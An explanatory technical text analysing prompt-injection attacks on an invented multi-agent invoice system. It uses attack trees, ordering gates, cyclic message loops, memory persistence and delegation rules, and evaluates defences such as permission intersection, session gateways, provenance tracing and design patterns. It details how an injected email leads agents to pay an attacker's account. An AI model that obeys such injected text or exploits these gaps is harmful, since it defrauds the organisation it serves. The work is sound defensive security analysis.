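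A message's authority is what the receiver will do because of it. Coordinator acts on a summary as if it were an order, so in this system the summary has all the authority the attacker needs. If a clerk had to approve every new bank account, the same summary would only start a review, and the join would hold only if the analyst added the leaf "the clerk approves the new account".

An attacker may be able to write a whole message, fill in one field, or only influence a decision between "approve" and "reject". To get money sent to their own account, the attacker has to control the account number. Control over a covering note would be enough only if the note could cause Payer to change the number.

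For the join between Coordinator and Payer, the comparison looks like this:

| | Payer's leaf requires | Coordinator's threat delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| Channel | A delegated task | A delegated task |
| Authority | Payer will pay without further approval | Payer pays any request of up to €10,000 |
| Content | An account number the attacker chose | The same, if the number survives Reader's summary and Coordinator's request |

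The last row shows a weakness in the trees' wording. Coordinator's root, "Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose", does not specify which parts of the request the attacker chose, so it would still fit if the attacker had influenced only the amount. "Coordinator sends a payment request naming the attacker's account" would be a better name for both the root and Payer's leaf. Identical wording helps an analyst find possible joins, but it does not prove that any of them is valid.

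### A join that fails

Suppose the company redesigns the invoice system so that Reader can output only an amount and a date. Software outside the model rejects anything else. Each supplier has its own address for sending invoices, which tells the platform which supplier to pay, and Coordinator looks up that supplier's account in a list that only the finance staff can edit. (Like the rest of the system, this redesign is invented.)

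The attacker can still send a fake invoice, and Reader can still believe it. However, the worst that Reader can now send is an amount and a date the attacker chose. The sender, channel and authority are the same as before, but the join fails on content. The attacker no longer controls any free text, so the message cannot contain an instruction or a new account number. Payer's and Coordinator's trees now look like this, with better names for the events:

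```
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [AND]
├─ Coordinator sends a payment request naming the attacker's account  [AND]
│  ├─ OPEN INPUT: Coordinator receives an account number the attacker chose
│  └─ Coordinator puts the number in a payment request
└─ Payer carries out the request
```

Payer ∘ Coordinator has the type 1 → 1, so it is not yet a complete attack. Components other than Reader may be able to fill the open input, so the analyst should compare it with the outputs of every other component before marking it as impossible. For example, someone might be able to change the supplier list by deceiving a member of the finance staff.

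Reader's new output can also join to another tree, whose root is "Payer pays a supplier money it is not owed". That threat requires control over the amount, which the attacker still has. A stranger would gain little from sending the company's money to a real supplier, but a dishonest supplier could profit from inflated invoices. The redesign therefore removes the route to the stranger's account but leaves one that a dishonest supplier could use. With the old wording, an analyst might have kept the first route, because the attacker still "chose" part of the request, and overlooked the second.

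The protection depends on the software that checks Reader's output. If the developers had merely told Reader in its prompt to send an amount and a date, an injected instruction could make it send something else, and the original join would still be valid. A free-text "notes" field could also restore the join if Coordinator reads the notes and can act on them.

### Checking joins with states and effects

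Researchers have developed more formal ways to catch a bad join. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2018) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It describes each attack by two sets of system states, those in which the attack begins and those in which it has succeeded. An analyst refines a tree by replacing a leaf with a more detailed subtree that has the same starting and final states. Filling an input with another component's tree is one such refinement.

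Kammüller calls such refinement purely syntactic. It changes the diagram but does not guarantee that the attack is possible, even if the less detailed attack was. To establish that, he adds a test of validity:

- A leaf is valid if, from every one of its starting states, the system can move in a single step to one of its final states.
- An AND is valid if its parts are valid and line up. The first part begins where the whole attack begins, each later part begins where the previous one ended, and the last part ends at the goal.
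- An OR is valid if each alternative is valid and ends at the goal, and the alternatives together cover all the starting states.

In the original invoice system, Reader's attack leaves Coordinator a summary that names the attacker's account. Coordinator's step begins in that state, so the two steps can be joined. After the redesign, Reader's attack leaves Coordinator only an amount and a date. Coordinator's step still requires an account number the attacker chose, so the test fails at the same join that the comparison of content had ruled out.

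Kammüller proved that if a tree passes this test, the system can reach the attacker's goal from the starting states. Kammüller also proved that if the system can reach the goal from a finite, non-empty set of starting states, some valid attack tree exists. A company may not have drawn that tree, so it may still be open to attack even if all its own trees fail the test.

A leaf passes if the move to a final state is possible, even if it rarely happens. An agent that obeys an injected instruction once in a thousand runs therefore counts as vulnerable, which fits the cautious assumption that a model may follow any instruction that reaches it. The main obstacle is writing down the system's states and all its possible moves. For a language model, the full state would include all the text the model has received. Recording only which fields of which messages the attacker controls would probably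 be more practical, but this would miss attacks that depend on the exact text.

In *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), Nishihara, Souma and colleagues propose attaching an effect to every node, meaning the change the attack directly causes in a particular object. The effect of one attack can then serve as the precondition of the next. The children's effects must together imply the parent's effect at an AND node, while each child's effect must imply it separately at an OR node. If no suitable mapping connects the children's effects to the parent's, the branch is inconsistent.

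They tried this on a vehicle network, in which an attacker interferes with an authentication function in the powertrain through the tyre pressure monitoring system. An early version of the tree had two inconsistent branches. One went straight from tampering with a function to the system misbehaving. An altered function has no effect until something runs it, so the researchers added that step. The other branch broke an attack on one function down into an attack on the whole powertrain software, which is larger than the function, so they rewrote the node to name the function.

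Similar mistakes are easy to make with agents. For example, a tree that goes directly from a false entry in the supplier file to the stolen money lacks a leaf for the payment that uses the entry. An analyst might also join "the attacker influences Reader" to a leaf that requires control of the account number in Reader's summary, but an attacker who influences Reader may not control that field.

Nishihara and colleagues also rank effects by strength. Data that an attacker can read must be accessible, but accessible data may be unreadable, for example because it is encrypted. They therefore give encryption as an example of a defence that weakens an effect without removing it. The redesign of Reader is similar. An attacker who controls the whole text of a summary also controls any account number, amount and date in it, but one who controls only the amount cannot choose the account. A join is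 valid if the effect that the upstream agent delivers is at least as strong as the one that the downstream leaf requires.

Both methods were designed for conventional systems, and Nishihara and colleagues say that defining the effects for every node is tedious without software support. Their test can show that a branch is wrong, but not how to break an attack down correctly. For most joins between agents, a written comparison of sender, channel, authority and content is probably enough. A company might reserve a full state model for joins that lead to payments or other serious harm. It should also repeat the comparison whenever a team changes an agent's output format, because one new text field can make a join valid even if the receiving agent hasn't changed.

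## Handling the order of steps and agents that message each other in a circle

The joined tree for the invoice system lists the events that lead to the theft but not the order in which they must happen. Often the order is obvious. For example, Reader must open an email before copying it. But once Payer checks requests against a supplier file, whether the same events lead to a theft can depend on their order. Replies between agents cause a different problem. Coordinator sends tasks to Reader and Reader sends summaries back, so an analyst who traces each message to its cause can go round in a circle without reaching a leaf.

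### When order decides the outcome

In the invented system with a supplier file, suppose Payer checks each request as soon as it arrives and discards any whose account number does not match the file. If Reader has already put the attacker's account number in the file when a request to pay that account arrives, the numbers match and Payer pays. If the request arrives before Reader changes the file, Payer finds the supplier's old number there and discards the request.

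The earlier tree connects the request and the file entry with an AND, which means the same whichever child comes first, so the tree counts both cases as successful attacks. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) explain in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* that two common ways of giving a tree a precise meaning cannot express order. One treats the tree as a logical formula, in which doing something twice is the same as doing it once. The other treats it as a set of alternative attacks, each of them a multiset, a collection that can contain the same action several times but does not record the order of its members.

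Jhawar and colleagues therefore define a third gate, the sequential AND or SAND, which succeeds only if all its children succeed in the order given. With this gate, the attack on the supplier file looks like this:

```
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [SAND]
├─ e: Reader opens the attacker's email
├─ Reader prepares both deceptions  [AND]
│  ├─ c: Reader copies the account number into its summary
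│  └─ u: Reader updates the supplier's entry
├─ t: Coordinator turns the summary into a payment request
└─ p: Payer finds that the numbers match and pays
```

As a formula, this is SAND(e, AND(c, u), t, p). Reader can do c and u in either order, but both must come before t.

Some writers assume that the steps under every AND happen in order. Kammüller's validity test, for example, requires each part of an AND to begin where the previous one ended. Using separate gates for ordered and unordered steps is more informative, because the analyst can show where the order matters.

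### What a tree with SAND means

Jhawar and colleagues give these trees a precise meaning with series-parallel graphs. Such a graph has one start and one end, and each arrow in it is an action. A tree stands for a set of these graphs, one for each way of carrying out the attack:

- A leaf stands for a single arrow.
- An OR pools the graphs of all its children.
- An AND takes one graph from each child and places them side by side, with a common start and a common end.
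- A SAND takes one graph from each child and connects them end to end.

The tree above has no OR, so it stands for just one graph, where ∥ means "in either order or at the same time":

```
e → (c ∥ u) → t → p
```

Changing how Payer works can change the graph. If Payer held all requests until an evening payment run and only then compared the numbers, the update could also come after the request. The graph would then be e → (u ∥ (c → t)) → p, and the attacker would have more time to change the file.

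These graphs also count repeated actions separately, so writing e inside both branches would describe an attack that needs two emails.

Two trees describe the same attack if they stand for the same set of graphs. Jhawar and colleagues prove that a set of rewriting rules reduces every tree to a unique standard form, so two teams can compare their trees mechanically. Trees without a SAND gate keep their multiset meaning, so an analyst can add the gate only where order matters.

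The company could stop an attack that relies on a single email by having Reader send every summary before it touches the supplier file. The attacker could still send a second invoice after the update, so it would be better to prevent Payer from using new entries for several days, which would give finance staff time to call the supplier.

### Kill chains as single paths

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, from first entry to final harm. It corresponds to one ordered path through an attack tree. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose seven stages for attacks that begin with prompt injection. The invoice attack goes through four of them:

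| Stage | Meaning | Invoice attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | Reader opens the email |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's safety training or instructions | Not needed |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for useful data and tools | Not needed |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one session | The attacker's account number stays in the supplier file |
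| Command and control | The attacker sends the model new instructions | Not needed |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | The summary reaches Coordinator, and the request reaches Payer |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm | Payer pays |

Brodt and colleagues applied this list to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction, and their table of incidents adds up to 22. The figure of 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone, which may explain the discrepancy. No attack had more than five stages.

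In the same table, none of the three attacks from 2023 have four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. Many of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, so the increase is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals commonly do. Eleven of the 36 attacks involve lateral movement, but the table labels only one of them, a 2024 demonstration called Prompt Infection, as movement between agents.

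*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, divides an attack into four phases: the attacker's content enters an agent's context, corrupts its plan, spreads to other agents and causes harm. The phases follow a model of decision-making from military strategy, in which people observe, orient, decide and act. In the paper's example, an email corrupts a personal travel agent, which splits a fraudulent transfer into three harmless-looking messages. These pass through a logistics agent to a financial agent, which makes an irreversible payment. Piccardo and colleagues constructed this scenario, so it illustrates the phases but does not test them.

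A list of stages omits the alternatives that a tree records with OR. If the company stopped Reader from editing the supplier file, the chain above would break at the persistence stage, but a tree could still contain another way to change the file, such as deceiving someone in finance. The list also puts the steps from Reader to Coordinator and from Coordinator to Payer under one heading, although they are separate joins that need separate checks.

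Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. They also note that command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. A tree can include these requirements directly. Kill chains are still useful as checklists. For example, an analyst whose tree has no leaf for persistence should check whether any agent stores information between tasks.

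### Agents that reply to each other

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's theory of joining excludes cycles, which are chains of causes that lead back to their starting point. Series-parallel graphs cannot contain cycles either. Yet cycles are common in models of real systems. For example, *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) notes that they can occur in AND/OR models of industrial plants.

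The problem already appears with just Reader and Coordinator. Let A mean that Coordinator's messages contain the attacker's instruction, and let B mean the same for Reader's messages. There are four leaves:

- a: Coordinator picks up the instruction from a source other than Reader and passes it on
- b: Reader picks up the instruction from an email and passes it on
- m: Coordinator passes on instructions it receives from Reader
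- n: Reader passes on instructions it receives from Coordinator

The two trees are then:

```
A = a OR (m AND B)
B = b OR (n AND A)
```

Suppose no attacker has sent anything, so a and b are false, but both agents would pass on any instruction they received, so m and n are true. The equations reduce to A = B and B = A, which hold if A and B are both false or both true. In the second solution, each agent got the instruction from the other and nobody wrote it. Only the first solution makes sense, because an injected instruction has to come from outside the circle.

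An analyst can find the right solution by setting A and B to false and recalculating both until nothing changes. The table shows the result with no attack and with an attacker's email in Reader's inbox, which makes b true:

| Round | A, no attack | B, no attack | A, with the email | B, with the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | False | False | False | True |
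| 2 | False | False | True | True |
| 3 | False | False | True | True |

A fixed point is a solution that the equations leave unchanged. This procedure finds the least fixed point, in which an event is true only if it has to be. With only AND and OR gates, making an input true can never make an output false. Values therefore change only from false to true, and the procedure must stop after at most as many changes as there are events. It makes an event true only if that event is true in every solution, so the result contains no unnecessary true events. Starting with A and B true would have produced the infection without a source.

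Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, analysed the same pair of equations for equipment failures. He argues that where both answers satisfy the equations, false is correct, provided that all gates can be written with AND and OR and that no basic event ever reverses. The analyst can then eliminate the loop by substitution:

```
A = a OR (m AND (b OR (n AND A)))
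  = a OR (m AND b) OR (m AND n AND A)
```

Replacing the A on the right with false gives A = a OR (m AND b), which means the instruction reaches Coordinator's messages either from Coordinator's own outside source or from Reader's email. The same method gives B = b OR (n AND a).

### Which loops an analyst can cut

A quicker option is to delete one of the arrows that form the circle. Whether this is safe depends on where an attacker can enter. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, discuss three types of cycle in diagrams of attacks on computer networks. The examples in this table apply them to the invoice agents:

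| Type of cycle | Example | Effect of cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| No way in | Reader passes on an attachment's text only if Coordinator asks for it, and Coordinator asks only after seeing that text | None, because the attack can never begin |
| One way in | An email enters through Reader, and Coordinator later sends its text back to Reader in a task | Removing the arrow back to Reader does not change who can receive the text |
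| Several ways in | The text can also reach Coordinator through a payment result | Removing the arrow back to Reader deletes a real route |

In the last case, the attacker chooses an account holder's name, which Payer includes in its report. Coordinator then includes the name in a task for Reader, which can edit the supplier file. This can happen even if Reader has never opened an email from the attacker. An analyst who had removed the arrow from Coordinator to Reader because it seemed to be only a reply would miss this route.

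A cut that is safe today can also become unsafe. Matthews and colleagues point out that a new vulnerability can add entry points to a cycle that had only one, and the diagram will then lack a legitimate route. The same could happen when a developer connects Coordinator to a new tool.

Their own algorithm leaves the diagram intact. It traces the causes of an event backwards and, when it returns to an event it has already visited, counts that event's further contribution as zero. An analyst tracing causes by hand should stop only at events on the current path. If they also stopped at events from other branches, a step shared by both sides of an AND requirement would count as impossible the second time. The method is practical for large diagrams. The slowest simulations, with 15,000 nodes and every non-leaf node in a cycle, took about 155 minutes.

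If there are only a few agents, treating the cycle as a unit is probably simpler. Reader and Coordinator become one component with inputs a and b and outputs A and B, and the two formulas from the substitution describe what happens inside. The combined component has no loop, so the analyst can join it to Payer in the usual way, but has to recalculate the formulas whenever either agent changes.

The remaining option is to give each event a separate copy for each step in time. The equations become:

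```
A(k+1) = a OR (m AND B(k))
B(k+1) = b OR (n AND A(k))
```

Each message now depends only on messages from the step before, so no chain of causes can return to its starting point. Matthews and colleagues use equations of this kind, with every value starting at zero, and show that the values settle on a single result after finitely many steps. The disadvantage is size, and they report that one earlier method, which unfolded a network diagram into all its separate paths, was efficient only for networks of up to 70 machines.

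### Why memory needs time steps

All the shortcuts above assume that an event, once true, stays true. Stored information breaks this assumption, because its source can disappear while the information remains.

Porotsky uses repairable components to show that two systems can end with the same leaf values but different outcomes because of what happened earlier. Suppose an attacker's email reaches Reader at one company on Monday, and Reader and Coordinator both save the instruction and keep repeating it to each other. On Tuesday an administrator deletes the email, so b becomes false. A second company never received such an email. The leaves now have the same values in both companies, but only the first has infected agents. An analyst who restarted the calculation from false on Tuesday would wrongly clear them.

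For the supplier file, the analyst can write the history into the tree. Let M(k) mean that the file contains the attacker's account on day k:

```
M(k+1) = w(k) OR (M(k) AND s(k))
```

Here w(k) means that Reader writes the account into the file on day k, and s(k) means that nobody corrects the entry that day. Payer can make the fraudulent payment on day k only if M(k) is true and a matching request arrives.

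SAND alone is not enough for this because it records only the order of events. Suppose Reader changes the file on day 1, an employee corrects it on day 10, and the attacker's request arrives on day 20. The change came before the request, so the SAND is satisfied, but Payer finds the correct number and refuses to pay. If the request had arrived on day 5, Payer would have paid. The time-indexed equation distinguishes these cases because it also records whether the change was still in effect when the request arrived.

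The analysis also depends on how an agent reads its memory. Brodt and colleagues distinguish content that an application has to retrieve, such as an old email, from content in long-term memory that enters every later conversation. The analyst needs an extra leaf for retrieving the first kind. The second kind can affect the agent at every step until somebody removes it.

An attacker may also be able to change the instructions after planting them. In a 2024 demonstration called ChatGPT ZombAI, researchers stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a public website. A tree with a single leaf for the original injection would not show that the attacker could later pursue a different goal.

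The analyst can usually index only the stored information and the events that write, read or correct it, and treat faster exchanges between agents as a unit within each step. There should be enough steps to cover the longest time an entry might wait before an agent uses it. For a supplier that sends an invoice every quarter, daily steps would have to cover at least three months.

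## Removing branches that fixed permissions rule out

Once an analyst has added replies, loops and stored information, a joined tree can contain many branches that no attacker could complete. The analyst can identify these branches from the permission sets. Because the platform can refuse any tool call, an attacker can't complete a branch that needs a missing permission, even after fully hijacking every model in the system.

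### What a hijacked agent still cannot do

In the invented invoice system, an analyst might begin with every agent that could conceivably move the money:

```
The company pays an account the attacker chose  [OR]
├─ Reader calls the payment tool        ← remove: no payment permission
├─ Coordinator calls the payment tool   ← remove: no payment permission
└─ Payer calls the payment tool  [AND]
   ├─ Coordinator sends a payment request naming the attacker's account
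   └─ Payer carries out the request
```

Only the third branch remains. Limits on arguments can also rule out branches. Payer's limit rules out a single payment of €50,000 but not five payments of €10,000.

A missing permission is a better reason to remove a branch than a model's good behaviour in tests. Even if Reader ignored every injection in a test, a new wording or a new model could still make the attack succeed. The harm also depends more on the permissions than on the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

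A fixed permission rules out a branch only if no agent can change the permission and software outside the model enforces it. Not every agent framework enforces permissions this way. A line in Reader's prompt forbidding payments is not enough, because it relies on the model to comply.

### Two rules for delegated authority

Delegation complicates this, because an agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it to do the task. What the attacker can reach then depends on whose permissions apply to the delegated task.

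Under the first rule, each agent acts with its own permissions, whoever asked. Let P(x) be the permission set of agent x, and let T(a) be the set of agents that text entering at agent a can reach, including a itself. An injection at a can then reach the union of their permissions:

```
Reach(a) = union of P(x) for every agent x in T(a)
```

Under the second rule, authority can only narrow as it passes from one agent to the next. At the end of a delegation path, the last agent has only the permissions that every agent on the path shares:

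```
Authority(a1 → a2 → ... → an) = P(a1) ∩ P(a2) ∩ ... ∩ P(an)
```

Adding an agent to the path can reduce the set of permitted actions but never expand it, so a hijacked agent can only get other agents to do what it already had permission to do itself.

In the invoice system, the attacker's email enters at Reader, and its text can reach all three agents. The union of their permissions includes payments of up to €10,000 to any account, so the branch stays under the first rule. Under the second rule, Payer's authority is the intersection of the permissions along the path from Coordinator to Payer. Coordinator may only delegate tasks and Payer may only make payments, so the intersection is empty and Payer cannot pay the attacker.

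Payer cannot pay anyone else either, because requests for genuine invoices take the same path. To get its suppliers paid, the company has to grant payment authority separately, as part of the user's task. Suppose a finance clerk starts each payment run and the platform attaches the clerk's grant directly to Payer's task. The result depends on how much the grant covers:

| The clerk's grant | Genuine invoices | The attacker's invoice |
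|---|---|---|
| Pay any invoice up to €10,000 | Payer pays them | Payer pays it |
| Pay this month's invoices, but only to accounts on the clerk's list | Payer pays suppliers on the list | Payer refuses |
| Pay one named invoice to one named account | Payer pays that invoice | Payer refuses |

The last grant is the safest, but it leaves the clerk with much of the work that the agents were supposed to do. It also fails if the clerk copies the account number from Coordinator's report, because that number may have come from the attacker's email.

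Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, recommends a similar arrangement, in which each agent holds a short-lived token with only the permissions its current subtask needs. Ge also acknowledges that nobody can list in advance every call that a task described in ordinary language might justify. A company that wants flexible agents will therefore tend to grant broad permissions, which leave the attacker's branch open.

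The second rule has another gap. Reader's summary is a report, not a delegated task, so Coordinator acts on it with Coordinator's own authority. An analyst should therefore trace delegated tasks to find out what each agent may do, and also trace the text passed between agents to find out who can influence them.

### The confused deputy

The first rule makes any agent with useful permissions a potential confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

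Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The programmers first added a system call for switching between the two, but some of their applications needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one. The clerk's narrowest grant similarly names the account and authorises the payment in one item, so Coordinator can pass the grant on but cannot redirect the payment.

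Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and permission lists are fundamentally different, and they formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting, because a valid credential may let the agent into a system without determining what it may do there.

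### When each permission is safe alone

Suppose the company now limits Payer to suppliers in a register, which lists each supplier's approved bank account. Payer and Reader cannot edit the register. Coordinator can, because suppliers sometimes change banks and the company wants the agents to handle this. (The register replaces the supplier file in the earlier examples and is also invented.)

Payer's new limit appears to remove the theft from the tree, since the attacker's account is not in the register. But Coordinator can put it there:

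```
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [SAND]
├─ The attacker's account enters the register  [OR]
│  ├─ Reader edits the register        ← remove: no permission
│  ├─ Payer edits the register         ← remove: no permission
│  └─ Coordinator edits the register  [AND]
│     ├─ Reader sends a summary saying the supplier has changed banks
│     └─ Coordinator treats the summary as a reason to update the entry
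├─ Coordinator sends a payment request naming the attacker's account
└─ Payer finds the account in the register and pays
```

Coordinator can edit the register but cannot pay anyone, and Payer can pay but cannot add an account. Each permission set is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who examined the agents one at a time would probably approve both. Companies often divide duties this way between two employees so that neither can commit fraud alone. The division protects the company less here because one email can influence both steps, as with the supplier file.

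Removing Coordinator's editing permission rules out the branch again. Someone in finance then has to enter every change of bank details, preferably after calling the supplier on a known number.

### Blocking combinations during a session

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a way to keep such permissions while preventing their combined use. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed record of each session. In this record, an agent's scope has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and a set X of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway calculates the new scope from both of theirs:

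```
(R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

This is the intersection rule with prohibitions added. Permissions can only shrink along the path, and prohibitions accumulate. Payer can therefore pay only if Coordinator's scope also includes payments, even though Coordinator never needs to make one. The gateway also keeps a budget for each session, which limits things like the number of irreversible actions and the depth of delegation.

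To protect the register, the company would add the pair "edit the register" and "make a payment" to X. After Coordinator edited the register, the gateway would block any payment for the rest of the session.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. The first is that the resources an agent can damage never increase from one agent to the next along a delegation path, because the scope can only narrow and the remaining budget can only fall. However, the theorem holds even if the scope never narrows, so a company that gives every agent the same wide scope satisfies it without containing any damage. The theorem also doesn't rule out Reader influencing Coordinator through a summary, because Coordinator then acts within its own, wider scope.

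The second theorem applies when every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one pair of actions in X. No sequence of actions that the gateway allows can then produce such an outcome, because the first action of a pair is already in the session's history when an agent requests the second. This holds only if X is complete and fixed for the session and the gateway handles requests one at a time.

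The session matters most for the register, because an attacker could have the account changed on Monday and send an invoice on Tuesday. If these are separate sessions, the gateway allows both actions, which Muruaga lists as a known limitation. The user's declared task can also cancel the prohibition on a pair of actions by authorising both, as it would if the clerk asked the agents to update supplier details and pay invoices. The gateway can also prohibit ordered sequences, such as opening mail, then editing the register, then paying, and the task cannot cancel these prohibitions.

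Muruaga tested the design on three public sets of attacks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, the test checked whether the rules would block each attacker's tool call. For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran live agents and inserted the attacker's call after the first legitimate one, to imitate a fully hijacked model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Test set | Type of attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
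|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Stealing data takes at least two actions, reading and sending, so a prohibited pair can stop it. When Muruaga removed a single pair from X, 39.9% of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. The direct harm cases that remained needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Stopping them would require checking the action's arguments, which Muruaga leaves to other tools. The original invoice attack is of this kind because Payer makes a permitted payment to the wrong account. To block it with this gateway, the company would probably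 have to list each approved account as a separate resource.

The protection also reduced completion of the user's task by 13.9 percentage points across 949 AgentDojo tests, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approval for high-impact actions. In banking, the part of AgentDojo closest to the invoice system, the gateway stopped every attempt to send money to an attacker, but task completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with approvals.

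These results depend heavily on the quality of the rules, which Muruaga wrote separately for each test set. Progent, a system for setting rules on individual tool calls, also let no attacks through in a matched comparison on AgentDojo with handwritten rules, so the comparison gives no reason to think that prohibited pairs work better than careful rules for single calls. The register is a stronger argument for pairs, because each call there looks acceptable by itself.

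### Tracing where a value came from

Another approach is to check whether the account number in a payment came from a source that the company trusts for account numbers. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, include such a check in a formal definition of security for a single agent. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- Task alignment: the user's objective is acceptable, and the agent's steps so far serve it.
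- Action alignment: the new action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: every input that acted as an instruction came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the objective anyway.
- Data isolation: a permission graph allows information to flow from its source to where the action sends it.

The third condition in the combined formula has no effect, because the words after "or" repeat the second condition, so any action that meets the second also meets the third. This matters for payments, as in Siu and colleagues' example of a recipe website that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but their source condition would accept it, so only data isolation could reject it.

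In the invoice attack, paying the invoice also appears to serve the company's objective, so the outcome depends on whether the permission graph lets information flow from a supplier's email to the payment tool. If it doesn't, the attack fails, as long as the system can trace the number back through the request and the summary to the email.

Siu and colleagues assume a perfect function for this tracing and describe building one as an open problem. They report that every attack in the 87 papers they reviewed violates at least one of the four conditions, but they do not claim that an agent meeting all four is secure. They also leave open how authority should pass between agents and how to combine guarantees about separate agents. The definition does not cover unsafe combinations of steps that each satisfy it. In their example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later makes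 the folder public.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a practical version of the tracing check. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate model uses only the user's request and the list of tools to plan the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important argument. Another component then compares the agent's actual calls with the plan. In the paper's example, an attacker plants a false flight code in a hotel listing. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks the booking even though booking a flight is part of the task.

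With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 79% to 76%. When AuthGraph ran without its check on sources, 18% of attacks succeeded, so knowing which tools an agent may call was not enough to prevent them.

If the invoice system had such a check, the company could require account numbers to come from the register, and a number taken directly from an email would fail. But if Coordinator had already copied the attacker's number into the register, Payer would read it from there and the check would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, in which an attacker corrupts the authorised source. They also designed AuthGraph for a single agent, so it does not follow a value from one agent to another. The register therefore needs its own tree, with "the register contains an account the attacker chose"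 as the top threat.

### Choosing permissions and paying for them

The company can also avoid many of these branches by choosing permissions carefully at the start. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
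- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta's examples show how a developer can remove or restrict each property, and the invoice system could follow them in these ways:

| Properties kept | Change to the invoice system | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Accept invoices only from trusted senders | New suppliers cannot simply email an invoice |
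| A and C | Cut the agents off from the real bank account and supplier data | The system cannot pay anyone |
| A and B | Require a clerk to approve each payment | Payments are slower and need staff time |

Applying the rule to one agent at a time could make the system look safer than it is. Reader has A and B, since the mailbox is private. Payer appears to have only B and C, because its requests come from another of the company's agents. But the stranger's text reaches Payer through Coordinator, so the system has all three properties. An analyst should therefore apply the rule to every path in the joined tree. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it.

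Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, offer more specific designs. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns, which would have quite different effects on the invoice attack:

| Pattern | How it works | Effect on the attacker's account number |
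|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Blocks it if every payment on the list uses a registered account |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The number can still end up in a planned payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted value | Blocks it if the value cannot contain an account number |
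| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and a model with tools handles the results as variables it cannot open | The number can travel inside a variable |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a program first, then runs it on the data | The number can still reach the payment call |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Little effect, since the number comes from an email |

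Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most a malicious file can then cause is its own misclassification as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting a fake invoice.

Three of the patterns prevent the email from adding new actions but still let it supply the account number. They would stop an injected order to forward the whole mailbox, for example, but not a plausible change of bank details. The patterns that block the number would also block a genuine change. This is hard to avoid because the fraudulent email and the honest one ask for the same thing, so permission to act on the honest request without further checks also covers the fraudulent one.

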